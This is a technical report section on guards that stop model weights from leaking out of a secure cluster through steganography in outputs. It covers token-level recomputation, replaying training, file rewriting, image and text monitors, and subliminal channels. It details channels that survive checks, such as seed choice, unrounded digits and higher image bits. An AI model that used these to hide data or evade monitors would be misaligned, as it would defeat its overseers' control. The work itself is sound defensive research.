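Even genuine outputs don't always match exactly when they are recomputed. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different types of chip add in different orders, and a single chip can also change its order when it handles more requests at once. Occasionally the difference is large enough to change a word, and the guard has to accept such changes. Rinberg and colleagues set out to measure how much data an attacker could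 hide in them.

### Testing one word

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and separate code then uses a random number to pick the token. The seed determines the random numbers, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the choice.

Suppose a model has written "The cat sat" and is choosing the next word from four candidates. One common method, the inverse probability transform, lays the candidates' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the word whose interval contains it.

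| Next word | Interval | Score if the random number is 0.30 | Score if it is 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0 to 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| down | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| beside | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| quietly | 0.95 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The scores estimate how likely an honest machine was to pick each word with this seed. The trusted machine's probabilities may differ slightly from the cluster's, which would shift the boundaries between words. Rinberg and colleagues allow for this by spreading the random number u into a bell curve of width σ and measuring how much of the curve falls inside the word's interval, from a to b:

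score = Φ((b − u) / σ) − Φ((a − u) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the table assumes that σ is 0.01. If the random number is 0.30, only "on" is acceptable. An attacker who sends "down" fails the test, even though a word with a 25 percent probability would not stand out to a reader or trigger a perplexity filter. A random number of 0.58 is close to a boundary, so a guard with a threshold of 0.01 would accept both "on" and "down", and the attacker could hide log₂ 2 = 1 bit by choosing between them.

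vLLM, a popular program for running models, uses a different method called the Gumbel-max trick. It adds a separate random number to each token's raw score and picks the highest total. The corresponding estimator calculates how likely the token in the file was to come top if numerical noise had shifted the scores a little. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use a simpler measure, the gap between the total for the trusted machine's choice and the total for the token in the file. In their tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they did not, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

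### The security game

To turn these scores into a guarantee, Rinberg and colleagues define a game between the guard and an attacker with one half inside the cluster and one half outside:

1. The two halves agree on a plan and any secret keys they want.
2. The inside half receives the seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the compressed weights.
3. It sends a response, which the guard either flags or passes.
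4. If the response passes, the outside half tries to reconstruct the string, and wins only if every bit is right.

A guard is (α, ε)-secure if it flags at most a fraction α of honest responses and no attacker can beat random guessing by more than ε.

In the main version, the outside half also knows the seed. Suppose the guard accepts a response of ℓ tokens only if an honest machine would produce it with a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). There can be at most 2^(ℓτ) such responses, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. By choosing among them, the attacker can send at most ℓτ bits, or τ bits per token, whatever the hiding method.

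The limit is lower if the outside half does not have the seed. The paper estimates that numerical noise leaves about 2 percent of tokens undetermined, usually between two options. If the attacker also has little time to search for responses with unusually many such tokens, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token, or about 1.25 kB for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens.

A stricter design releases the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. The paper's formula for this design gives 0.86 bits per token, which is much higher than the limit for the less strict design and appears to be a mistake. The formula counts every token that the attacker cannot control as a transmission error, although half of those tokens would match the attacker's intended bit by chance. Correcting this gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

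### The verification server

In the proposed system, a trusted log records every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server checks a random sample of the answers with an approved copy of the model. It feeds the question and the complete answer into the model, which calculates the probabilities at every position in a single pass instead of generating the answer again. This usually processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generating an answer does. One changed word also does not invalidate the rest of the comparison, because the server checks each word in the context of the words actually sent.

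Rinberg and colleagues tested the Gumbel-max version on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chat conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many tokens the guard would have accepted at each position instead of simulating particular attacks. This count sets an upper limit on how much data any attack could hide.

On the 30-billion-weight model, about 0.1 percent of honest tokens received the worst possible likelihood score. The team therefore added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's top few choices (the top eight in the main result) before any randomness was applied. A token that fails only the likelihood test is "suspicious" and counts as carrying up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A token that fails both tests is "dangerous" and counts as carrying as much as any token can.

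On the 30-billion-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the system left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the information that the tokens could otherwise carry. Stealing the weights would therefore take more than 200 times as long.

The slowdown is relative to an attacker who can send any token, at about 16 bits each. That attacker's output would be gibberish, which a perplexity filter could catch. With recomputation, the upper limit is half a percent of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token, which is 5 kB for the 1,000 answers. Without recomputation, the same answers could hide about 16 kB at the chat-model rate used earlier, or 150 kB at the rate for more varied English. Recomputation therefore reduces the leak by a factor of about 3 to 30 against an attacker who already writes natural text. The attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured stayed below the limit, hiding at most 0.047 bits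 per token when the attacker knew the seed.

### The false-positive rate

The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate for this result as "< 10⁻²", or below 1 percent, but its introduction gives "10⁻²%", or 0.01 percent. The introduction is probably right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in percent, so 10⁻² on the axis means 0.01 percent.

The difference matters because the rate applies to tokens, not whole answers. At 0.01 percent, the guard would wrongly flag about 50 of the 500,000 tokens in the 1,000 answers, and about 5 percent of the answers would contain at least one flagged token. At 1 percent, nearly every answer would contain one. Both rates count only "dangerous" tokens, and the main result also allows up to 0.5 percent of tokens to be "suspicious", which could add 2,500 more.

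A guard that rejected a file for a single flagged token would therefore block a lot of legitimate work. It could instead pool the scores for each job, user or machine, as with other detectors. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a particular pooling method.

### When the match can be exact

Much of the disagreement between runs comes from how a busy service operates. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and found that the answers branched at about 5 percent of the points they reached. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B, running on the team's own system, branched at only 0.2 percent. Operators of an isolated cluster can control its software and workload as the team did, which should make genuine answers easier to reproduce.

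With enough information about the original run, the match can be perfect. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, ran unmodified inference software on several types of Nvidia chip. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things were the same:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form actually used
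- the way the software divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
- the number of requests the chip processed together at each step, known as the batch size

The exceptions were routines in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These made the outputs of one compressed version of Qwen3-8B unrepeatable until Cankaya switched to a different routine. Such routines have become rare in software for running models.

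The trusted machine does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding decision of four types of Nvidia chip. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although repeated runs of several such models on real chips matched each other.

Exact matching removes the tolerance that an attacker could exploit and makes a single mismatch strong evidence that something is wrong. However, an attacker who controls the cluster may also control the record of the run. For example, malware that can set the batch size can choose among several slightly different genuine results. For a planned test, the defender can set the batch size in advance and reject any other value. The defender can also use routines that give the same result for every batch size.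 Earlier versions of these routines reduced throughput by about 20 percent, according to Cankaya, but DeepSeek reports very little overhead for those in its V4 model.

### How many outputs to check

If a share p of outputs contains payload and the guard rechecks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance of catching hostile outputs hardly depends on the total number of outputs. If 1 percent are hostile, checking 460 gives a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that checking 12,460 gives the same chance of catching at least 100. If only 0.1 percent are hostile, checking 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 conversations a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would keep about three high-end processors busy for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token.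 Imitating the chips' rounding would require at least ten times as much computation.

The formula assumes that every check detects a payload if one is present and that the attacker cannot predict which outputs the guard will choose. Under those conditions, spot checks protect the weights well. Suppose a thief hides 150 kB in each set of 1,000 answers and the guard rechecks 1 percent of the sets. Moving a 10 GB compressed model would take about 67,000 sets, but the guard would catch the thief after 100 on average, when only 15 MB had left. A thief who wants a 32-byte encryption key needs only one set and has a 99 percent chance of avoiding detection.

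A research cluster can close that gap by rechecking everything. This costs under $2.50 per set, the same as a review by a language model. The published work relies on sampling because a company that serves millions of customers has far more text to check.

### Evaluation results

This method suits transcripts of a model answering fixed questions very well, because the defender can choose the questions, seeds and settings before the test. The defender can also turn off features that complicate the comparison, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods with speculative decoding.

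The trusted machine should use the same type of chip and software as the cluster where possible. Karvonen and colleagues found that using a different type made small deviations on Qwen3-30B-A3B hard to distinguish from the noise in honest runs. When the setups matched, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest deviation they tried.

Once the guard has verified the answers, a trusted copy of the grading script can calculate the 1,000 pass-or-fail marks from them, and a trusted plotting program can draw the figure. The guard can release these versions and discard the cluster's. It could also replace the answers with its own, but generating them all again is slower than checking them in a single pass.

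Transcripts from agents are harder to recompute because each tool result becomes part of the input for the agent's next step. The trusted machine can rerun a program in a sealed environment, but a web page may have changed since the agent read it. If the cluster supplies its own record of the page, the guard is relying on the cluster it is checking, and the record could contain a payload.

Some other methods for verifying models would not stop hidden data. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server saves a fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates text. A checker can recompute the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the server generated the text, and in the paper's tests this always detected a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, someone could write any text they liked, run it through the correct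 model and obtain a valid fingerprint, because the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. The fingerprints also take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or 4 MB for the 1,000 answers, which is more than the answers themselves. If a cluster uses these fingerprints, they should stay inside it.

### Replaying training

A loss curve is harder to verify than an answer because each point depends on every training step before it. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Training also relies more on routines whose results depend on which thread finishes first, although Cankaya notes that developers of frontier models already tend to prefer repeatable alternatives.

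Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced training runs exactly on three types of chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The original machine calculated at higher precision than it needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded which way it had rounded any value that another chip might round differently. The checking machine then rounded those values the same way. This made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower and checking 1.3 to 1.7 times slower. The models were small, with 23 million and 117 million weights. A dishonest trainer could still choose how to round the borderline values, but the researchers expect this freedom to be small because the checker needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step.

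More recent systems replay only part of the run. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer regularly saves the model's state and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, so the trainer cannot change the saved state later. The checker then reruns randomly chosen short segments. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, checking k of them catches the trainer with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Replay was essential because none of the statistical detectors tested could recognize a fabricated run that reused genuine statistics. In total, the method took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the checker also trained a complete model for comparison. The models tested had at most 500,000 weights.

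*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including Qwen3, and let the trainer and checker use different chips. Its method compares gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights, and allows for the differences the researchers measured between machines that ran the training honestly. Spot checks added 14.3 percent to the computation needed for training. The system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest segments when the settings stayed the same, and it caught every attack the researchers tried.

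All three systems are designed to catch someone who trains the model incorrectly. An attacker who wants to leak weights can train it correctly and change only the losses written to the log. The gradients and saved weights would then be correct, so the guard also has to compare the logged losses with those from the replay. If the replay is exact, the guard can check every digit. If the replay is approximate and gives 2.314309 where the log contains 2.314217, the guard has confirmed only about four digits and should not release the others.

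The next table shows results for spot checks on the earlier loss curve of 100,000 steps, divided into 1,000 segments. Its figures hold if replay is exact and the attacker uses the 18.7 spare bits in each value.

| Segments altered | Hidden data | Chance of detection, 10 segments replayed | 50 replayed | 200 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 bytes | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.3 kB | 10% | 40% | 89% |
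| 100 | 23 kB | 65% | 99.6% | Practically certain |

Replaying 50 segments repeats 5 percent of the training. For a run that cost $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4, this would cost about $3.9 million. The guard would spend this to check a file that can carry at most 400 kB, when it could instead cut that capacity to 2.4 kB by dropping digits and points that nobody needs. Replay makes more sense for small experiments, or where a developer already does it to detect sabotage.

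### What cannot be recomputed

Some research data records events that will not repeat exactly. A second run cannot confirm how long each problem took, how hot a chip became or when a network cable failed. It cannot confirm timestamps either, though the guard can add its own when a file arrives.

Logs of failed training jobs are hard to check by recomputation, which is a serious gap because they are among the largest files researchers request. If a faulty chip caused the failure, a replay on working hardware will not fail, so the guard cannot tell whether the error messages are genuine. If the cause was a programming error, replaying the last few steps may reproduce the failure and most of its messages. The guard can also easily verify random identifiers in a log if the software generates them from a seed the defender controls. This would remove up to 16 MB of space for hidden data from a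 million-line log.

The guard cannot recompute notes written by people either. It can ask the researcher to confirm that a note is theirs, but this does not help if the researcher is working for the attacker.

### Choices left to the attacker

A perfect match shows that the output follows from the inputs. It does not show who chose the inputs or why.

Rinberg and colleagues warn that their guarantee largely fails if an attacker can choose the seeds. Software that generates each answer ten times with different seeds and chooses which version to send can leak log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per answer. Over 1,000 answers, that is about 415 bytes, enough for several encryption keys. This is a poor way to steal weights because each extra bit per answer doubles the number of attempts needed. Leaking 20 bits per answer, or 2.5 kB over 1,000 answers, would take about a million attempts at each answer and cost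 around $2.5 million in computing. The defence is to have a trusted system generate each seed from a secret key, and to log and limit retries. The report should also leave out the seeds, since 64-bit seeds for 1,000 answers could carry 8 kB of hidden data.

Questions are a bigger risk because answers often repeat part of them. If compromised software can write a payload into the questions, rerunning the model faithfully will produce the same answers, so those that repeat the payload will pass the check. The questions should therefore come from a signed copy prepared outside the cluster.

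The choice of experiment can also carry a little information. Software that can pick any of 1,024 approved tests can send 10 bits with each choice. Requiring a researcher to request each test would remove most of this capacity.

The weights are harder to control. To check last night's version of a model, the trusted machine needs last night's weights, which come from the cluster that may be under attack. If those weights make the model put a payload in its answers, the rerun will reproduce the payload. This check is safest for older versions whose weights the defender has already fixed and recorded.

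### Trusting the verifier

The verification server needs a full copy of the weights, so a thief could steal them from there too. Its major advantage over the cluster is that it needs to send out very little. If it returns only "pass" or "fail" for each of 50,000 files a day, it can leak at most about 6 kB a day, even if an attacker controls it completely. An attacker could still use the server to approve files that the cluster had altered.

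Simple recomputation has a weakness. If the cluster and the verifier share a compromised software library, they may produce the same payload, and the outputs will match. To address this, Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several verification servers, managed by different teams and isolated from one another. They also suggest using a version of the code from before the attacker is known to have entered the system.

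Separately written software would reduce this risk, but it usually brings back some numerical noise. When Karvonen and colleagues used a different program to run Qwen3-30B-A3B, the differences in honest outputs were about as large as those caused by one of the faults they were trying to detect. Cankaya's imitation of the chips may avoid this trade-off because it is separate code that still produces identical bits. It is slow, but it may be fast enough for a guard that checks a few hundred thousand tokens a day.

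In principle, the cluster could supply a cryptographic proof that it had done the calculation correctly, which would remove the need to trust the verifier. In early 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that one such method would take about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

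## Rewriting outputs to remove hidden data

A guard can rewrite the timings, timestamps and error messages that no trusted machine can recompute. It treats every file as if it contained hidden data, copies the values the researcher needs into a new file and discards the original. Nobody has to investigate false alarms, but the guard also alters files that contain no hidden data.

Rewriting limits how much hidden data can get out, whatever the hiding method, because the attacker's accomplice sees only the file that the guard wrote. If the guard can produce N different files, each one carries at most log₂ N bits of payload.

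Lossless rewriting steps reduce N by merging versions of a file that mean the same thing, so the researcher loses nothing. Lossy steps, such as rounding, discard real information. A developer can apply lossless steps to every file from the first day, but should agree on lossy steps with the people who use the files.

### One standard form

Evaluation results often leave a cluster as JSON files, and software can write the same record in many ways. Seven fields can appear in 5,040 orders, so the order alone can carry log₂ 5,040 ≈ 12.3 bits per record, or 1.5 kB over 1,000 records. The number 0.5 can also appear as 0.50 or 5e-1, and extra spaces between fields don't change the data. Canonicalization allows only one version of each record, for example with the fields in alphabetical order, one way of writing each number and no extra spaces.

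The guard should build the output file from the values instead of editing the original. Rebuilding drops every unknown field, every comment and anything after the end of the data, while editing removes only the oddities that the guard's programmers anticipated. The guard can usually also leave out metadata such as the author's name, the software version and the time of the last edit.

Text needs cleaning at the level of single characters. Unicode, the standard character set, includes invisible characters and letters from different alphabets that look identical, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "o". The guard can delete the invisible characters and replace the look-alikes. Metere treats these steps as lossless, which is reasonable for an English log. But Persian and Hindi use some of the invisible characters to control how letters join, and Russian is written in Cyrillic, so the guard must know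 which language a file should contain.

The guard can replace many of the random identifiers in a log with numbers assigned in order of first appearance, so that the first process becomes 1 and the next new one becomes 2. Engineers can still see which lines belong together. In a log of a million lines, random identifiers could carry 16 MB of hidden data, and renumbering removes all of it if each identifier appears only once. If every line can belong to any of 1,000 processes, the pattern of repeats can still carry about 10 bits per line, or 1.25 MB in total.

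### Rounding and thinning a loss curve

Canonicalization barely reduces how much hidden data the 100,000-step loss curve can carry, because most of that capacity is in the digits themselves. Rounding each loss to three significant digits leaves about 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits per loss, which cuts the capacity from 400 kB to about 125 kB. Then keeping only every hundredth point cuts it to about 1.25 kB.

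| What the guard keeps | Points | Bits per point | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 100,000 | 32 | 400 kB |
| Three digits of every point | 100,000 | 10 | 125 kB |
| Every hundredth point, unrounded | 1,000 | 32 | 4 kB |
| Three digits of every hundredth point | 1,000 | 10 | 1.25 kB |

Thinning helps much more than rounding here, and researchers are less likely to miss what it removes. If a cluster exported 100 of these small curves a day, a thief who filled them completely with stolen data would need about 220 years to move a 10 GB compressed model. A single curve could still hold 39 encryption keys of 256 bits.

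The guard has to choose the points itself. If software in the cluster could pick any 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, the choice could encode about 1 kB of hidden data, nearly doubling the capacity. The guard could instead export the average of each group of 100 losses. This gives a smoother curve in the same space, but it is no more secure, since an attacker who writes all 100 losses also controls their average.

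Rounding a loss of about 2.31 to three digits leaves it precise to 0.01. That is enough to see a curve fall or jump, but not to compare two training methods whose final losses differ by 0.003. The researcher can calculate that difference inside the cluster and export it as one extra number, which takes about 10 bits.

Adding random noise is an alternative to rounding. Noise of up to 0.005 in either direction leaves about as much capacity for hidden data as rounding to the nearest 0.01. But if the cluster exports the same curve 100 times with fresh noise, an accomplice can average the copies to remove most of the noise. Rounding gives the same result every time, so averaging doesn't help, and the curve is easier to compare with a replay.

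Rounding keeps the digits that the researcher reads, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule can hide the payload in those digits, for example in the third instead of the seventh. The altered loss values may look odd enough for a detector or a reviewer to notice, but rewriting cannot remove the payload without also removing the loss curve.

### Drawing plots outside the cluster

If the researcher wants a plot, the guard can send those 1,000 numbers to a plotting program outside the cluster. The researcher's request can specify the title, colors and axes. The resulting image may be 3 MB, but only 1.25 kB of data came from the cluster. Nobody has to trust the plotting program with secrets, because it has no access to the weights.

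The guard could also draw the plot itself, since a fixed program cannot add payload that was not in the numbers. However, the plot would use more of the outbound cap than the numbers, and the guard would need more software.

Cleaning an image from the cluster is much less effective. Metere tested a method that reduces the brightness levels in each color channel from 256 to 64. The tests used a 128-by-128-pixel picture with random bits hidden in either the lowest or the second-lowest bit of each blue value. A receiver who recovers 50 percent of the bits is only guessing. The last column of the table gives the total capacity of a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image with the same number of levels.

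| Levels per channel | Largest change to a value | Recovered from the lowest bit | Recovered from the second-lowest bit | Total capacity, larger image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3 MB |
| 128 | 1 | 50.0% | 100% | 2.6 MB |
| 64 | 2 | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2.25 MB |
| 32 | 4 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 1.9 MB |
| 16 | 8 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 1.5 MB |

Metere chose 64 levels because that was the gentlest setting that defeated both hiding methods, and the picture looked unchanged. Metere acknowledges that an attacker who hides data in the third-lowest bit instead would recover all of it. In the larger image, that bit could hold 375 kB, as much as the lowest bit could before cleaning and 300 times as much as the rounded numbers.

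The tests also show why a guard should treat every pixel. When Metere reduced all pixels to 128 levels and a random quarter of them to 64, the receiver still recovered 87.8 percent of the data in the second-lowest bit. At that accuracy, a sender using error correction could get nearly half a bit of payload through per value.

A guard can replace a heat map with a coarser grid of rounded values, and a screenshot of a results table with the table itself, before either leaves the cluster. Photographs and model-generated images have no such substitute, so the cautious choice would be to block them or require researchers to view them inside the cluster.

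### A monitor for messages, images and sound

The image cleaner is part of a larger system that Metere published in May 2026 for AI agents that send messages. Each outgoing text passes through up to ten stages. The system first puts the text into a standard form, then looks for secrets and random-looking strings before it makes any lossy changes, since those could erase the evidence.

| Purpose | Stages |
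|---|---|
| Detect | Search for passwords and marked secrets; measure randomness; flag repeated messages that differ only cosmetically |
| Rewrite | Put text in standard form; collapse runs of spaces and punctuation; standardize synonyms and grammar; rephrase with a language model |
| Limit | Add random delays; control the rate and volume of messages; send filler traffic |

To measure how much hidden data survived, Metere wrote fifteen encoders, which hide data in text, images, sound or timing, and a matching decoder for each. The tests used mutual information:

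I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

For random hidden bits, the measured leak is 1 bit per bit sent if the decoder is always right and 0 if its answers are unrelated to the hidden data. A decoder that guesses may get 52 percent right by luck, and the usual formula would count that as a leak of about 0.001 bits per bit sent. Metere's calculation corrects for chance.

Fourteen of the fifteen encoders got no data through when every stage needed for the tests was switched on. The default settings, which apply only the lossless steps and the block on passwords and other credentials, closed only five of the nine text-content channels tested. Data hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms and base64 strings still got through in full, although the monitor flagged it every time.

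A guard cannot completely standardize an image's average brightness without ruining the picture, so brightness can still carry hidden data. Metere's system allows eight brightness levels, which limits this channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. Two levels would limit it to 1 bit but distort the pictures more.

A result of zero means only that a particular decoder could not read what a particular encoder had hidden. A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any encoder and decoder could achieve, so these tests can show that a channel is open but cannot prove that it is closed. The encoders for the two lowest image bits scored zero, but the third-lowest bit, which was not tested, could still carry hidden data freely. The defender can get a guarantee only by counting the files that the guard can produce.

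Metere created both the attacks and the product under test, and has a commercial interest in the result through Enclawed, the company that sells the product. Metere invites others to add encoders, and results from independent attackers would be much stronger evidence.

### Signed images and paraphrased text

Metere's design would need changes on an isolated cluster. The monitor leaves images and sound untouched if an approved program has signed them. Metere assumes that attackers have not compromised those programs, and accepts that a compromised program could sign anything until it restarts. On the cluster, the attacker may control the plotting library, and the exemption would then let a plot carry the full 3 MB of hidden data again. Only software in the guard should be able to grant the exemption.

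The other part is the language model that rephrases outgoing text. If this model is unavailable, the monitor sends the text unchanged to avoid delaying messages. A guard for model weights should hold the text instead. Metere left the rephrasing model out of the tests because its output varies and the tests had to be repeatable, so there is no measurement of how much hidden data survives rephrasing.

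Rephrasing reliably removes a payload only if it turns all equivalent versions of a sentence into the same text. Metere's simpler, rule-based stage does this for listed synonyms, contractions, and active or passive sentences, and all four encoders that relied on those choices failed against it. A language model can change much more of the wording, but it may still paraphrase two versions of a sentence differently, and the difference can carry data. The text could also contain hidden instructions for the model to copy some of it exactly.

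Even perfect rephrasing keeps the facts, so an attacker can still hide data by choosing which facts to report. Rephrasing would also ruin many of the transcripts that researchers request, because they often want to study the model's exact words. It suits a paragraph of comments on the results better, although the guard could simply omit the comments.

### File rebuilding in commercial guards

Organizations already rebuild files to protect themselves from malware. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) takes a file apart, removes anything that could run code, such as a spreadsheet macro, and assembles a clean copy. Like a guard against hidden data, CDR can stop an attack without recognizing it.

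Independent laboratories have tested one such product, OPSWAT's Deep CDR, with excellent results. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* (2024) gives it 100 percent both for making malicious files safe and for keeping files usable. In SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)*, testers hid threats in office documents, web pages and archives. In September 2026, OPSWAT (2026) announced that the product had also scored 100 percent in an AV-Comparatives test of more than 300 cases in about 50 file formats.

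These tests concern files meant to harm whoever opens them. None of the three laboratories appears to have measured how much hidden data an outgoing file could still carry. SecureIQLab reports that the product cleans every image because any image might contain steganography, but does not report how many hidden bits survive.

A good usability score may count against a product meant to remove hidden data. OPSWAT advertises that rebuilt files keep their layout, formatting, tables and formulas, and an attacker can vary each of these to hide data. A better test for a weight guard would put known payloads into ordinary outgoing reports, as Metere did, and count the bits that survive.

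*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) studies files that are valid in more than one format. It describes ImSan, a tool that writes a new image without any extra content before or after the picture or in its comment areas. This removes an archive attached to the end of a plot, but not data in the pixels, which needs separate treatment. The paper leaves tests of commercial tools for future work.

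Government guidance distinguishes between sanitizing a file, which removes dangerous parts and keeps the rest, and converting it to another format. New Zealand's security manual (GCSB, 2025) describes conversion as more secure and recommends it for outgoing as well as incoming data. Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) gives examples such as converting spreadsheets to comma-separated values, PDFs to plain text, and slides to images. Plain text and comma-separated values suit a weight guard because they discard fonts, positions and colors. Converting a slide to an image preserves all of these, so it may remove a macro but let most of the hidden data through.

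Rebuilding also exposes the guard to attack, because its software has to read files that an attacker may have written. Some archives, for example, expand until they use up the memory of the machine that opens them, so the Australian Signals Directorate advises setting limits on unpacking. Simple formats are safer because a program that reads 1,000 numbers can be short enough for a person to check completely, while software that reads PDFs is large and complicated.

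Speed should not be a problem. Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* describes a guard tested at up to 6 gigabits per second, or about 65 TB a day, far more than the 137 MB the research cluster may export. The independent tests Boeing mentions cover speed, reliability and ease of use, but not hidden data.

### Encrypted files

None of these methods works on an encrypted file. The guard cannot round a loss or remove a comment that it cannot read, and changing the encrypted bytes would normally make the file useless. The guard must therefore either see the unencrypted file or refuse the export.

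The Australian Signals Directorate likewise requires gateways to decrypt files for checking, unpack archives and block anything they cannot inspect. If a file must stay confidential, the directorate suggests decrypting it on a dedicated system in a suitably secure environment before the checks. On a research cluster, this would let the guard's software inspect a sensitive report without showing it to the guard's operators.

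If a guard decrypts a file to inspect it but then forwards the original encrypted copy, hidden data can still get through. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains this with the example of equipment that monitors a nuclear test ban. The country that hosts the equipment wants to check that its messages contain only the agreed data, so it receives a key to decrypt them. If each message has two encrypted versions that decrypt to the same text, the host will approve either one, and the choice between them can give the receiver one extra bit. With 2ⁿ versions, the choice can carry n bits.

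Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Modern encryption usually adds a random value to each message so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results. If that value is 128 bits long, malicious software can replace it with 16 bytes of payload and leak a 256-bit key in two files. The guard can close the channel by discarding the cluster's encrypted copy, rebuilding the plaintext and encrypting the result with its own key and random value.

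### Hidden data in signatures

Digital signatures can contain a subliminal channel too. In one scheme that Simmons examined, a third of each signed message was the message itself, a third was needed to prove that it was genuine, and the remaining third could carry hidden data. A mathematician broke that scheme within a week of Simmons presenting the paper, but Simmons had found a channel of the same size in ElGamal signatures, which rely on a different mathematical problem.

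Some modern signatures use a random value of about 256 bits, which can hold about 32 bytes of hidden data, enough for a complete encryption key. With 100 signed files a day, the channel would carry only 3.2 kB a day, and moving a 10 GB model would take more than 8,000 years.

Making the signing software deterministic only partly solves the problem. With Ed25519, the method Metere's monitor uses, software that follows the standard always produces the same signature for a given file. But someone who holds the signing key can produce many other signatures that also pass the check. A signature scheme closes this channel only if each file has exactly one valid signature, a property cryptographers call uniqueness.

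Rebuilding a file invalidates the cluster's signature, so it is simpler for the guard to check that signature, remove it and sign the rebuilt file with its own key. For the same reason, a human reviewer who signs an export should approve the rebuilt version, not the cluster's original.

### Cryptographic reverse firewalls

Sometimes the guard is not allowed to read a message or hold the keys. For these cases, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* proposes a device that sits between a possibly compromised computer and the outside world and changes the messages that pass through, without access to any of the computer's secrets. A good reverse firewall keeps the system working, preserves its security and stops the computer from leaking data.

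It can do this by adding randomness of its own. In ElGamal encryption, the computer chooses a random number r and sends two values, gʳ and m × hʳ, where m is the message, g is a public number and h is the recipient's public key. The firewall chooses another random number, s, and multiplies the values by gˢ and hˢ:

(gʳ, m × hʳ) → (gʳ⁺ˢ, m × hʳ⁺ˢ)

After the firewall rerandomizes the ciphertext, the recipient still decrypts the same message, but the ciphertext no longer depends on the random value r that the computer chose. This removes any payload hidden in that choice. The firewall needs only the public key, so it cannot read the message. A developer can place several firewalls in a row, run by different teams, and only one of them has to work correctly.

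Public-key encryption is slow for large files because it takes much more computation than ordinary encryption. Most systems therefore use it only to send a short random key, which then encrypts the file. Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls*, showed that a reverse firewall cannot easily repair this arrangement. A compromised computer can choose a key that the attacker already knows, and to replace it, the firewall would have to convert the whole file from one key to another without decrypting it. The researchers also proved that any encryption method that allows this could itself serve as public-key encryption, so it could not be faster.

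In their solution, the sender and recipient agree on the short key together, while the firewalls add randomness to the negotiation. The most secure version takes four messages and a small number of public-key operations. Dodis, Magri and colleagues (2025) later designed a similar system around Signal, a widely used private messaging protocol, and it adds only a constant amount of work.

Another approach is to remove the random choices. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway designed an encryption method that uses a counter instead of a random value, so each message has only one valid encrypted form at each step. A firewall can then pass the messages on unchanged. This protects against compromised software only as long as its messages decrypt properly, because the software can still leak data through faulty ones.

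Reverse firewalls can stop a compromised computer from leaking data to someone who taps the line, but not to the intended recipient, because the message itself can carry the data. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that if a system exists to let a sender tell a receiver something, no firewall can keep it working and also prevent the sender from leaking data to that receiver. In a weight theft, the laptop on which a researcher opens the report may be compromised and extract the hidden data, so the guard still has to read and rebuild the report before encryption.

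## How far fixed formats bound the leak

A report rebuilt by the guard contains only the values the researcher asked for, but an attacker can still hide a payload in them. The guard can limit that payload by permitting fewer values. If it allows only N distinct messages per release, each release can leak at most log₂ N bits, whatever the encoding.

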